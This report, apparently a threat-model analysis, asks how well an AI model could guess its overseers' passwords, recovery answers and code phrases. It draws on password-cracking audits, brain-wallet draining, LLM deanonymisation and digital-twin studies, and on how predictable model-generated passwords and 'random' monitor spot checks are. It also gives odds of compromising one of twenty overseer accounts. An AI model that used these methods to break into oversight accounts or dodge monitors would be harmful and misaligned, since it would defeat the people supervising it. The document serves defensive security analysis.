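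Experts may do better than this when it matters. Someone who understands passwords may knowingly use a weak one for a forum and a strong one for work, and a leak from the forum would show only the weak one. But Bonneau found that people with a payment card on their Yahoo account hardly chose better passwords than anyone else. Knowing the advice also isn't enough for most people. Xiu and Wang cite a survey in which 91% of people knew that reusing passwords was risky, but other surveys found that well over half reused passwords or made only simple changes to them.

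### Three small language models that guessed badly

PassLLM had extra training on leaked passwords. A general-purpose model would not normally have this training, and one study seems to suggest that it would guess poorly. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a program to create 20,000 imaginary people, each with a name, birthday, location, hobbies, favourite word and password. They gave three freely available language models everything except the password and asked each model for ten likely passwords per person.

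TinyLlama, the best of the three models, found 1.34% of the passwords, even though the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation when checking the answers. The other two found 0.64% and 0.57%. Traditional guessing methods found far more, from 17% to 31% in one of the paper's tables, though the text gives 33% for a simple method that the table puts at 22%. The conclusion also names the wrong model as the best. These inconsistencies make the exact figures unreliable, but they don't change the overall result.

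The study is very weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The largest model it tested has 1.1 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and was small even by the standards of 2025. Current frontier models are much more capable, and many can write and run programs. Such a model could use the traditional methods that easily beat TinyLlama instead of relying on its own guesses.

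The test also has problems. A program, rather than people, chose all the passwords. Simple rules found up to a third of them within ten guesses, which suggests that the program often put details from the profile into the password. The study therefore measures how well a model can recover one program's habits. The researchers also limited the models to 50 to 80 tokens, or word fragments, for each list of ten passwords, so some lists may have been cut short. One model had the same success rate with ten guesses as with one, as we would expect if it rarely produced a usable second guess.

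Model size doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026) used a version of PassLLM with half a billion parameters, fewer than TinyLlama has. It tries the same guesses, up to 20,000, on everyone. With its original instructions, it found 2.02% of the test passwords. The researchers then had other language models repeatedly rewrite the instructions, without changing the guessing model, and the best version found 8.48%.

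Part of this gain may be luck, because Mazin and colleagues chose the best instructions using the same passwords on which they reported the result. But all the rewritten instructions in that run averaged 6.89%, still more than three times the original rate. Testing a model with a single fixed instruction, as Rehman and colleagues did, can therefore make it look much worse at guessing than it is.

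Rehman and colleagues also argue that skill with ordinary language doesn't carry over to passwords. But *PassGPT+* (2026) presents evidence that general training on language helps a model learn the passwords people choose, which makes sense because people build many of them from words, names and phrases. The results from three tiny models are no reason to think that a frontier model would guess badly without special training, though none of this evidence establishes that it would guess well.

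### How far the results apply to AI staff

The people in these studies had mostly signed up for consumer websites, some of them long ago. The leaks that Pal and colleagues used date from 2017 or earlier, and include those of Myspace, LinkedIn and Yahoo. Many of those users had little to lose, and websites often let them choose almost any password. Audits of staff passwords, such as the one at the US Interior Department, give a better picture of a real workplace. Among the guessing studies, the test at Cornell is probably the best guide, because it used active accounts with modern protections. But its users were members of a university, not operators of a critical system.

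Leaked collections also overrepresent weak passwords. If a website stored hashes, a password normally appears in a readable list only after somebody has guessed it, so the strongest ones tend to be missing. Pal and colleagues removed about 1.5 million entries that were still hashes, and they acknowledge that their test passwords may therefore be weaker than average. Their test also included only people with at least two leaked passwords.

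The letters in people's passwords tend to follow their native language, and the datasets behind TarGuess came only from Chinese and English-speaking users. AI companies recruit worldwide, so a model that had learned mostly from one country's passwords might be worse at guessing some of their employees' passwords. But it could do better if it knew where someone grew up, as Bonneau's simulation with Portuguese speakers showed.

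The share of AI staff who reuse their passwords is unknown. Li and Wang cite studies in which between 20% and 59% of users reused a password exactly, and another 21% to 33% made slight changes to an old one. An employer can block exact reuse by checking new passwords against known leaks, as Cornell did, but this doesn't catch a variant that has never leaked. Pal and colleagues built a strength meter that compares a new password with the user's old ones. Its full-size version recognised 99% of the passwords that targeted guessing could find. About 40% of its warnings were false alarms, which might annoy users but seems acceptable for an oversight account.

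Many workplaces require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and Pal and colleagues note that this can stop an attacker who has the right password. All the success rates in these studies count correct passwords, so the share of accounts an attacker could enter may be lower.

Password managers make the biggest difference. If an engineer uses one to generate a separate random password for every account, neither an old password nor a birthday helps anyone guess a new one. Xiu and Wang report that most people still manage their own passwords, partly because they distrust the software and partly because they don't want to keep everything in one place. AI staff may well use password managers more than most people do, but a few exceptions can undo much of the benefit.

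Suppose that any one of twenty overseers can approve an action, that all of them made up their own passwords, and that the guesser has an old password from each. KNNGuess guessed roughly 10% of security-savvy users' passwords. At that rate, if the passwords are independent, the guesser has about an 88% chance of getting at least one. If eighteen of the twenty switch to random passwords, the chance is still 19%, nearly all of it from the two who kept passwords they made up.

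## Password audits, recovery questions and Bitcoin brain wallets

Most people in the guessing studies had picked a password for an ordinary website, perhaps years earlier and without much thought. Government employees who log in to an official network have more to protect, and so do people who secure their savings with a memorised phrase. Auditors and researchers have tested the secrets of both groups, as well as answers to recovery questions.

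### The Interior Department audit

The US Department of the Interior manages the national parks and other federal land. In 2020 its inspectors cracked some passwords while testing the department's wireless networks, so they decided to test passwords throughout the department. Greenblatt (2023), then the department's inspector general, gave Congress the results in his testimony, *DOI Cybersecurity Threats*.

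The inspectors recovered 18,174 of 85,944 active passwords, or 21%. Of these, 288 opened accounts with elevated privileges, which have more power over the system than ordinary accounts, and 362 belonged to senior officials. Greenblatt gave no total for either group, so we can't tell from these figures whether administrators chose better passwords than their colleagues.

This was an offline test, so only time and equipment limited the number of guesses. The testers spent less than $15,000 on a system that ran open-source software. Their word list came from leaked passwords, dictionaries in several languages, government terminology and pop culture, and the software altered and combined the words according to set rules. The system recovered 13,924 passwords, or 16% of all accounts, in the first 90 minutes. It recovered only 4,250 more in another eight weeks.

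Almost all the cracked passwords (99.99%) met the department's complexity rules, which required at least 12 characters and three of four types: capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols. Most were a single dictionary word with enough added or substituted characters to satisfy the rules. The most common, Password-1234, has 13 characters and all four types, and was used on 478 accounts. Rules about length and character types can't detect that hundreds of people have chosen the same password. A blocklist of common passwords could have caught Password-1234, but none of the department's bureaus had one.

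One account in 180 therefore had the same password, which puts the min-entropy at about 7.5 bits. Yahoo had very few password rules, and its users' passwords had a min-entropy of 6.5 bits in Bonneau's study. By this measure, the department's rules added about one bit.

If twenty overseers independently chose their passwords the way these employees did, a single guess at each account would have about an 11% chance of finding at least one password. Someone with the inspectors' equipment and a stolen file of the password hashes would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one.

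The department also required a new password every 60 days. Greenblatt cites NIST's observation that people who have to frequently change their passwords tend to alter one character or add one at the end, so Password-1234 might become Password-1234! at the next change. An AI model that finds an expired password in old messages may then be able to guess most of the current one.

Regular password changes should eventually make a stolen hash useless. To allow for this, the inspectors waited 90 days before they began, by which time the department should have disabled any account whose password had not changed. But 28% of the cracked accounts were in breach of the 60-day rule, so about 5,000 of the recovered passwords probably still worked.

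The inspectors could also tell from matching hashes that 20% of active accounts shared a password with another account, even when they hadn't cracked the password. This implies that the department's system did not salt its hashes, which made the inspectors' work much faster.

For many years, federal rules had required a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. The department applied them inconsistently, and 89% of its most valuable systems did not fully comply.

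The inspectors used no information about individual employees, but they knew which organisation they were testing, and Nationalparks2014! was one of the passwords they cracked. An AI model working inside an organisation would have the equivalent information, such as product names and internal jargon, and might also have the kind of personal facts that TarGuess and PassLLM use. The 21% is therefore not an upper limit, though with unlimited guesses the personal facts would probably add less than better hardware.

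Inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture have since run a similar test, described in USDA OIG's *USDA's Management of Password Security* (2025). They tried to crack the password hashes of the department's staff accounts to find out whether it was keeping out common and compromised passwords. They withheld the results from the public out of concern that the details would help people break the law. At the Interior Department, managers accepted all the recommendations, but the department's OIG lists two as open. One is to give priority to controls on senior and privileged accounts, which matter most for oversight.

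### Acquaintances who guess recovery answers

The Interior inspectors did not know the people whose passwords they cracked. The nearest human parallel to a guesser who knows the person who chose the secret is a study of recovery questions. *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used to let people reset their email passwords. Participants answered the questions, and then people they knew tried to guess the answers.

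Acquaintances the participants would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. People they did trust did better, guessing 28% for one provider's questions, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The study was small, with 130 people according to Threatpost, while Rediff's *Secret questions make e-mails vulnerable to hacking* (2009) mentions an experiment with 32 email users.

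Schechter and colleagues also measured how often a stranger could guess an answer by trying those most popular among the other participants. The stranger guessed 13% of answers within five attempts, not far below the rate for untrusted acquaintances. But many participants lived in the same area, which made their answers more alike and probably raised the stranger's success rate. Questions that users wrote themselves were no more secure, according to Dark Reading, since a stranger could answer 15% of them within five attempts.

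An AI model could combine the two approaches by looking for the answer in whatever it can read and trying popular answers when it finds nothing. It has a much better memory than an acquaintance, who has forgotten most of what a colleague said about his childhood. But the acquaintance may have visited the colleague's home or met his parents, and nobody writes down most of what is learned that way. It is hard to say which would guess better. The 17% does show that acquaintances can learn enough in ordinary life to answer quite a lot of these questions.

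Strangers have also looked up the answers to recovery questions. In 2008 someone took over the Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by answering questions that included her date of birth and where she had met her spouse. The student accused of doing it said he had needed less than an hour of online research, according to the technology magazine CIO. Light Blue Touchpaper (2010), a security research blog, mentions another case in which guessed answers exposed Twitter's internal company documents.

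### Google's analysis of recovery answers

*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) analysed hundreds of millions of answers from Google users and about 11 million account recovery attempts. This was far more data than Schechter and colleagues had, but the study covered only guessers who know nothing about the individual. It calculated how often such a guesser would succeed within k guesses by trying the most common answers first, which is again the sum of the k largest probabilities.

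| Users | Question | Guesses | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | Favourite food | 1 | 19.7% |
| English-speaking | Frequent flyer number | 1 | 4.2% |
| Spanish-speaking | Father's middle name | 10 | 21% |
| Arabic-speaking | First teacher's name | 10 | Nearly 24% |
| Korean-speaking | City of birth | 10 | 39% |
| Korean-speaking | Favourite food | 10 | 43% |

Bursztein and Caron (2015) revealed in *New Research*, on Google's security blog, that the most popular answer to the favourite food question was pizza. A guesser without Google's data could have found this out cheaply. The researchers paid $100 to put two of the questions to 1,000 people online, got the replies in less than a day, and found that the most popular replies worked very well as guesses.

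Airlines give each member a different frequent flyer number, so a single guess should almost never be right, yet the best guess worked for about one user in 24 because many people didn't give a real number. About 37% of those who admitted to giving false answers said they did so to make their answers harder to guess, but they tended to choose the same false answers, which a guesser could try first.

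False answers were also harder to remember, so people who made them up were more likely to lock themselves out. Only 9% of users could recall their frequent flyer number when they needed it. Across all questions, 40% of English-speaking users in the US failed to recall their answer, whereas more than 80% could use a code Google sent to their phone.

A false answer to a recovery question works very well if it is a long random string stored in a password manager. False answers are a problem when people make them up themselves.

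Asking two recovery questions helps less than it seems to. Bursztein and Caron calculated that with ten guesses, an attacker has a 14.6% chance of finding the father's middle name and a 6.9% chance of finding the city of birth, but only a 1% chance of getting both. Multiplying the two chances also gives 1%, so the answers are roughly independent for an attacker who tries the most popular answers first. They are much less independent for an attacker who has read about the family, because a single email about a grandparent's funeral could easily contain both. The second question also makes recovery harder for honest users, because only 59% of them remember both answers.

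All these figures assume that the attacker gets the stated number of tries and needs nothing else. Bonneau and colleagues point out that most companies limit attempts, and that at Google a correct answer alone was not enough to recover an account. The results apply more directly wherever a correct answer is enough, such as at a help desk that accepts a birthplace over the phone as proof of identity.

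### Bitcoin brain wallets

Researchers can rarely observe how quickly real attackers get past the recovery answers and staff passwords that protect valuable things. They can with Bitcoin because its ledger of payments is public.

Anyone who owns bitcoin has a private key, a very large number that authorises payments. Software normally draws this number at random, and the owner must store it safely. In a *brain wallet*, the key is the hash of a password or phrase, so the owner can memorise the phrase and store nothing. But anyone else who thinks of the phrase can compute the same key. Attackers can check guesses offline against a copy of the public ledger, and because the method uses no salt, each guess tests every brain wallet at once.

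In *The Bitcoin Brain Drain*, Vasek, Bonneau and colleagues (2016) tried about 300 billion passwords and phrases. They found 884 brain wallets used between September 2011 and August 2015, worth around $100,000 in total. All but 21 had been emptied, usually within 24 hours and often within minutes. About a dozen "drainers" were competing to take the money as soon as it arrived.

*Measuring Bitcoin-based Cybercrime* (Vasek, 2017) later extended the search to 3.9 trillion candidates, thirteen times as many as the first study, and found 1,730 wallets, roughly twice as many. Some of these wallets had been created since the first study. Half of the wallets were empty within 32 minutes. The typical delay was hours until mid-2013, then fell to minutes or seconds as the drainers automated their work.

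Many of the phrases were long, but somebody had already written them down. Vasek's lists included song lyrics, quotations, Wikipedia text and messages from Bitcoin chat rooms. Usernames and comments from the discussion site Reddit matched 843 wallets, and none of the other lists would have found 120 of these. However long a forum sentence is, a guesser with a copy of the forum can try it as a single entry in a list. Training on much of the public internet exposes a language model to a great many such sentences, so an overseer who uses a favourite quotation as a code phrase is taking a similar risk.

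One popular phrase was "correct horse battery staple", which a well-known webcomic had used to show that four random words can make a good password. A website for creating brain wallets offered it as a default. The comic's method is sound, but each user has to pick new words at random, and people who copied its example used a phrase that every drainer already knew.

Some of the withdrawals were not thefts. The address that received the most money from brain wallets got it from a researcher who had emptied one by accident, and the address that received the second most belonged to an owner who had moved his own money. Vasek thinks most of the other withdrawals were not made by the owners. Their speed supports this, because few people would deposit money for safekeeping and take it out half an hour later.

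Neither study found evidence that people chose stronger phrases for larger sums. This fits Bonneau's finding that Yahoo users with a stored payment card had ordinary passwords, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Vasek ranked the phrases with a strength meter that overrates some weak ones, especially those with several words. Also, only about 5% of the wallets ever received $100 or more, so the comparison is mainly between people risking a few cents and people risking a few dollars.

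A bigger problem is that the researchers could count only the wallets whose phrases they had guessed. If another 10,000 people had each used six random words, none of them would appear in the results, and the true share of wallets emptied during the first study would be about 8% (863 of 10,884) instead of 98% (863 of 884). Nobody knows how many such people there were. The missing wallets could also hide a link between how much money people stored and how strong a phrase they chose, because anyone who protected a large sum with a strong phrase would be absent from the data. Vasek accepts that the findings are "necessarily incomplete". They show how quickly a guessable phrase fails when nothing limits the guesses, but not how many people choose one.

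In August 2015 Ryan Castellucci, one of the researchers, gave a talk about brain wallets at the hacker conference DEF CON. A popular website for making them went offline immediately afterwards, and the number of new ones dropped sharply. The drainers carried on as before. It is unclear whether users had heard the warning or had just lost the tool, but years of thefts on a public ledger had not caused a similar drop.

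### Real secrets compared with simulated attacks

The Interior inspectors had the hash of every active account, including those they failed to crack. Their audit therefore avoids the selection problem that usually affects studies of leaked passwords, where the strongest passwords tend to be missing. This makes it better evidence of how many people in a workplace choose weak passwords, and of how they respond to a rule meant to stop them. Hundreds of government employees responded to a 12-character minimum with Password-1234, which a simulation with old leaks would not have revealed.

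Simulations are better at measuring how much knowing about a target helps an attacker, because researchers can run the same attack on the same accounts with and without an old password or a birthday and compare the results. The Interior inspectors and the people who drained brain wallets made no such comparison. Schechter and colleagues came closest, but the gap between their 17% and 13% is too small, and their sample too local, to give a reliable figure.

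For AI oversight, the most important case is a guesser who knows the staff well and is trying to guess a secret that the staff consider important. Neither study tested this case, because the guessers in the audit were strangers and the acquaintance study used recovery questions for ordinary email accounts. The effects found in the two studies can't simply be added together, because they overlap, and an employee who uses Password-1234 is already an easy target for a stranger. Personal knowledge helps most against people who avoided common choices and picked something meaningful only to them, such as a child's nickname and the year of a house move. Whether an AI model could work out such details from what it reads depends on how well it can infer things that people never state directly.

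## What language models can infer about a person

Suppose an engineer has a dog called Biscuit, and her password is the dog's name followed by the number of her first flat. To guess it, a model would have to find out the name and the number, and work out that she had combined those two details and not, say, her favourite band and her birthday. Somebody may have written down the name and the number, but she chose the combination once, probably in a few seconds, and never explained it to anyone.

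Language models have become very good at finding facts about people, but it is much less certain whether they can predict a person's arbitrary choices. Researchers have studied the two abilities in separate experiments, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Identifying people from small clues

Most recent research on finding facts tests *deanonymisation*, which means working out who wrote an anonymous or pseudonymous text. This is demanding because the model has to notice small clues about someone's job, town and interests and combine them until only one person fits.

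In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from their posts. The users had all publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which give their real names and careers. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to find the person on the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name in 86 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

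*Recall* is the share of all the people whom the agent correctly identified, here 226 of 338, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of its answers that were right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

In a larger experiment, the researchers reversed the task and looked for a known person's pseudonymous account. This is closer to the position of a model at work, which already has its overseers' names. Given a LinkedIn profile and 1,000 Hacker News users to choose from, the language models found the right account 68.3% of the time, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. With 89,000 users to choose from, they still found the right account 55.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

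People writing under a pseudonym often mention things they would leave out of a professional profile, such as a home town, an illness or a pet. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier system of AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

Recall is probably lower for people who value their privacy, because everyone in these tests had openly linked the two accounts. Recall also depends on how much a person has shared. In another test, the models had to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with the same users' posts in more specialised ones. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

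A few details can be enough to identify someone if the model has a limited set of people to choose from. Netflix once published its customers' film ratings without their names, and researchers showed that they could link some of the records to public profiles on a film website. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a version of this task. They gave the agents 1,000 anonymous records and a few ratings from one record, with some ratings changed by a star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. The agents had to find the record the ratings came from.

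With only two ratings, GPT-5 chose the right record 79.2% of the time. The classical method succeeded 56.0% of the time when it tolerated a two-week difference in dates and 60.2% when it tolerated three weeks, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers had shifted the dates by up to three weeks. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, less often than the classical method. With eight ratings, both agents and the classical method succeeded at least 97% of the time, so GPT-5's advantage mattered only when there were few ratings.

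Ko and colleagues also tested an agent with web access on messier material. They selected 40 old search histories from the internet company AOL that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. It identified one person from 30 redacted ChatGPT conversations.

A model may also identify someone without being asked to. A separate test used two small tables that had one person in common. Users asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, but Claude 4.5 worked out who appeared in both tables in 70% to 80% of cases.

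### Newer models, and models without web access

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They generated 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people. When the strongest models expressed high confidence, they were right at least 89% of the time.

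Three freely downloadable models with no web search also named 15% to 28% of the people. Cutting off a model's internet access therefore doesn't remove what it learned in training about people with a public profile. The people in this test had chosen to publicise themselves, so the rates would be lower for most employees, but an AI researcher who blogs and gives talks might be almost as easy to recognise.

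Progress has been fast. Wen and Li compared models on 143 of the interviews, all of which at least one model had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95%. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so the gap overstates the progress.

The researchers then told the models not to identify anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but the right person's name still came up in its web searches for 62% of the interviews. Someone reading only a model's answers could easily underestimate how much it has found out.

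Writing style is a weaker clue unless the model has samples of the person's writing for comparison. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an agent based on GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors of a news article. When the agent had to find candidates on the web, its list included the true author 1.2% of the time. With a prepared database of journalists' earlier articles, this rose to 78.1%. A model that can read a company's chat has a similar collection of employees' writing.

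Engineers may be particularly easy to recognise. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines whether an AI company could tell who wrote an anonymous prompt. At a setting that accepted 10% of false matches, the paper's method linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of people in a set of coding chats, but only about 10% in a set of general chats.

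These studies tested most of the skills a model would need to find the answer to a recovery question, such as finding an old account, noticing a passing remark, and connecting that remark with a named person. None of them tested whether a model could find the answer itself.

### Digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that receives a lot of information about a real person and answers new questions as that person would. Digital twins are the best-studied case of a model using detailed information about a person to predict their choices, although a survey answer is very different from a password.

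For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model, which predicted the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of Americans' attitudes. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. In the original version of the study, the model matched the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey.

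*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions each so that others could build digital twins, which are language models set up to imitate particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate on questions they had not seen, or about 88% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers. But it also used the data to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, and found that twins could reproduce the average result while revealing little about which people differed from it.

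Figures such as 85% and 88% can overstate how well the model knows each person, because someone who knows nothing about the individual participants can also score highly. In the latest version of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, giving the most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so a method that treats everyone the same is already about 75% as accurate as the participants themselves.

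Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the twins from Twin-2K-500 more thoroughly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. They compared the participants' answers with those of three kinds of twin. One had the person's full set of earlier answers, another had only 14 demographic facts such as age, income and political party, and the third had no information about the person.

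| What the model knew about the person | Exact matches in Park and colleagues | Accuracy in Peng and colleagues | Correlation in Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (typical answers) | 59.3% | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Detailed interviews or survey answers | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Peng and colleagues found that hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 compared with the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Park and colleagues found a much larger improvement of about 12 percentage points.

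The questions may explain much of this difference. Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives and views on society, then predicted their answers to questions about politics, religion and family. In the interviews, people had stated about one in ten of these answers outright and given some basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about new situations that had little to do with the earlier questions.

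Park and colleagues also had the participants play games with a few dollars of real money, in which they decided how much to share with or entrust to someone else. The two-hour interviews had helped the model predict participants' opinions, but knowing about the person didn't help it predict their choices in these games. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

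### Why an accurate model may know little about the individual

Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833 because it was off by one step out of a possible six.

This makes it easy to score well on questions that most people answer similarly. Suppose half of a group choose 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a quarter choose 3, and a quarter choose 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone is exactly right for half the group and off by one for the rest. Its accuracy is 0.875, even though it can't tell the group's members apart.

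*Correlation* is a better measure of whether the model can tell people apart. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with those of the real people, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The average was 0.197, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Twins with no personal information still scored 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question.

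Two papers from November 2026 also found that models have trouble predicting how a person's answers differ from the typical ones. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the models' answers were more typical than those of the people they were imitating.

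These profiles explain only about a fifth of the variation in people's answers, so even a perfect model could not have done much better than 0.44 at predicting individuals from them. Asking the models again didn't help, because their answers varied far less between attempts than answers vary between real people with the same profile.

The other paper, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* by Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), is closer to the case of a model reading someone's messages. It gave models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and giving the models more posts didn't reliably reduce the errors. Some models did well on average because most people have fairly average personalities, but they were much less accurate for people with very high or low scores. The models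 included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which were old by then, so newer ones might make better use of the posts.

The best recent result for digital twins comes from Germany, where Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 further questions. Across 60 combinations of models and methods, the highest accuracy was 78.8% and the highest correlation was 0.590, three times the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found. The survey covers work, family and household matters, so many of the answers probably follow from other facts about a person's life. For example, a model that knows someone is retired can easily predict how many hours they spend at work.

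### From survey answers to secrets

Recovery answers are the easiest secrets to infer this way, because they are usually facts about the person. A model that can find and connect old posts might do better on a question about a home town than the acquaintances who guessed 17% of such answers.

Passwords are harder to infer because the guesser also has to predict how the person used the facts. But people often use such facts in typical ways, which a guesser can exploit without understanding the individual. PassLLM relied on typical patterns it had learned from other people's passwords. Twins' preference for typical answers is a serious flaw in a simulation of a person, but it matters much less to a guesser, who tries the likeliest passwords first anyway.

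Training on other people's choices also helped in the study by Park and colleagues. A conventional statistical method trained on other participants' answers to the same questions was 72.6% accurate, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interviews and surveys. A much smaller language model with both kinds of information reached 75.2%. Knowing how people generally choose passwords may therefore help a guesser as much as studying a particular person.

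The results for digital twins can't be converted into a success rate for guessing passwords. A survey question usually has only a few possible answers, and some of these studies gave credit for close ones, whereas a password has a vast number of possible values and must be matched exactly. On the other hand, a twin gives one answer to each question, while a guesser may have 100 tries. People also change their survey answers within two weeks, but they have to enter the same password every time.

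Better models may narrow the gap between finding facts and predicting choices, but so far there is little sign of it. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and got no better results overall from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The more recent Claude Opus 5.5 still couldn't use personal information to predict decisions about money. The data may also lack the information needed to predict these choices, which a better model can't fix. But a mailbox contains far more information than a survey profile, and nobody seems to have tested how well a current frontier model can predict someone's arbitrary choices after reading years of their messages.

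The engineer's password could be weak even if the model can't predict her choices. Suppose the password is her dog's name followed by the number of her first flat, which was in a building of 200. If the model finds the dog's name and tries it with a number after it, which is a common pattern, then trying the numbers from 1 to 100 gives it a 50% chance of guessing the password before the account locks. It doesn't need to know what the number means.

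## Passwords that language models generate and check

When an engineer asks an AI agent to install a database, the agent may choose the password itself and write it into the configuration file. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) points out that agents working on their own will also create accounts. Models have therefore chosen some of the secrets now in use, and these could include secrets that protect tools for monitoring other models. Knowing how a model behaves might help someone guess a password it chose, while personal details about the engineer, such as her birthday or her dog's name, would not.

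### Why text prediction is the opposite of random generation

A secure generator draws each character independently, with every character equally likely. To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Training rewards the model for putting most of the probability on whatever usually comes next. This makes its sentences readable, but a password needs the probability spread evenly across all characters.

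The same problem appears in much simpler tasks. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. Five other model families also each favoured one number.

Part of the cause may be the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, had models pick a digit from 0 to 9. One model put 66% of the probability on a single digit, while the version without this training gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Larger models also failed to pick digits evenly.

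Gu and colleagues also told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If the choice were truly random, an attacker who picked one server would avoid inspection 75% of the time. Against three Gemini models, an attacker who had learned their habits would avoid it 97% to 99.9% of the time. An AI monitor that chose its own "random" spot checks might have the same weakness.

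### Irregular's 50 requests

In February 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, which directly tested passwords generated by language models. Irregular was also involved in the Gemini test that spilled over into real companies. Its researchers asked each of several models for a password 50 times, starting a new conversation each time so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

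Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 distinct passwords and returned one of them 18 times. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed obvious patterns. For example, nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter.

None of Claude's 50 passwords repeated a character. About one in six truly random 16-character passwords would have no repeats, so 50 in a row is practically impossible by chance. Irregular suggests that the repeats may be missing because repeated characters look less random.

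Somebody who knew which password Claude generated most often would have been right on the first guess 36% of the time, which puts the min-entropy at about 1.5 bits. The sample was only fifty requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. Even a quarter would be far worse than at the Interior Department, where the most common password opened one account in 180. However, the guesser would have to know which model wrote the password and roughly what the user had asked for.

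### Two estimates of the entropy

Irregular counted how often each character appeared at each position in Claude's passwords. A random choice from 70 letters, digits and symbols has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has about 98 bits. More than half of Claude's passwords began with the same letter, and the first character had only about 2.08 bits. All 16 characters together had about 27 bits.

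The researchers could see GPT-5.2's probabilities directly because OpenAI's interface can return the five most likely tokens at each step. In these passwords, a token was generally a single character. The researchers treated all the remaining characters as a sixth option and calculated the entropy of each step. The first character had about 2.19 bits, and most of the later ones had less than the 1 bit of a coin toss. One digit had a probability of 99.7%. The 20-character password had about 20 bits in total, compared with more than 120 for a random one.

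Both figures are Shannon entropies, which can be misleading, as they were for company B, and an attacker's first guess at one of Claude's passwords would often be right. The 27 bits are probably also an overestimate, because adding up the entropy of each position treats the characters as independent, but in these passwords a character is often followed by a particular next one. If Claude had picked each password at random from 2²⁷ equally likely ones, the chance of at least one repeat in 50 requests would have been about 1 in 110,000.

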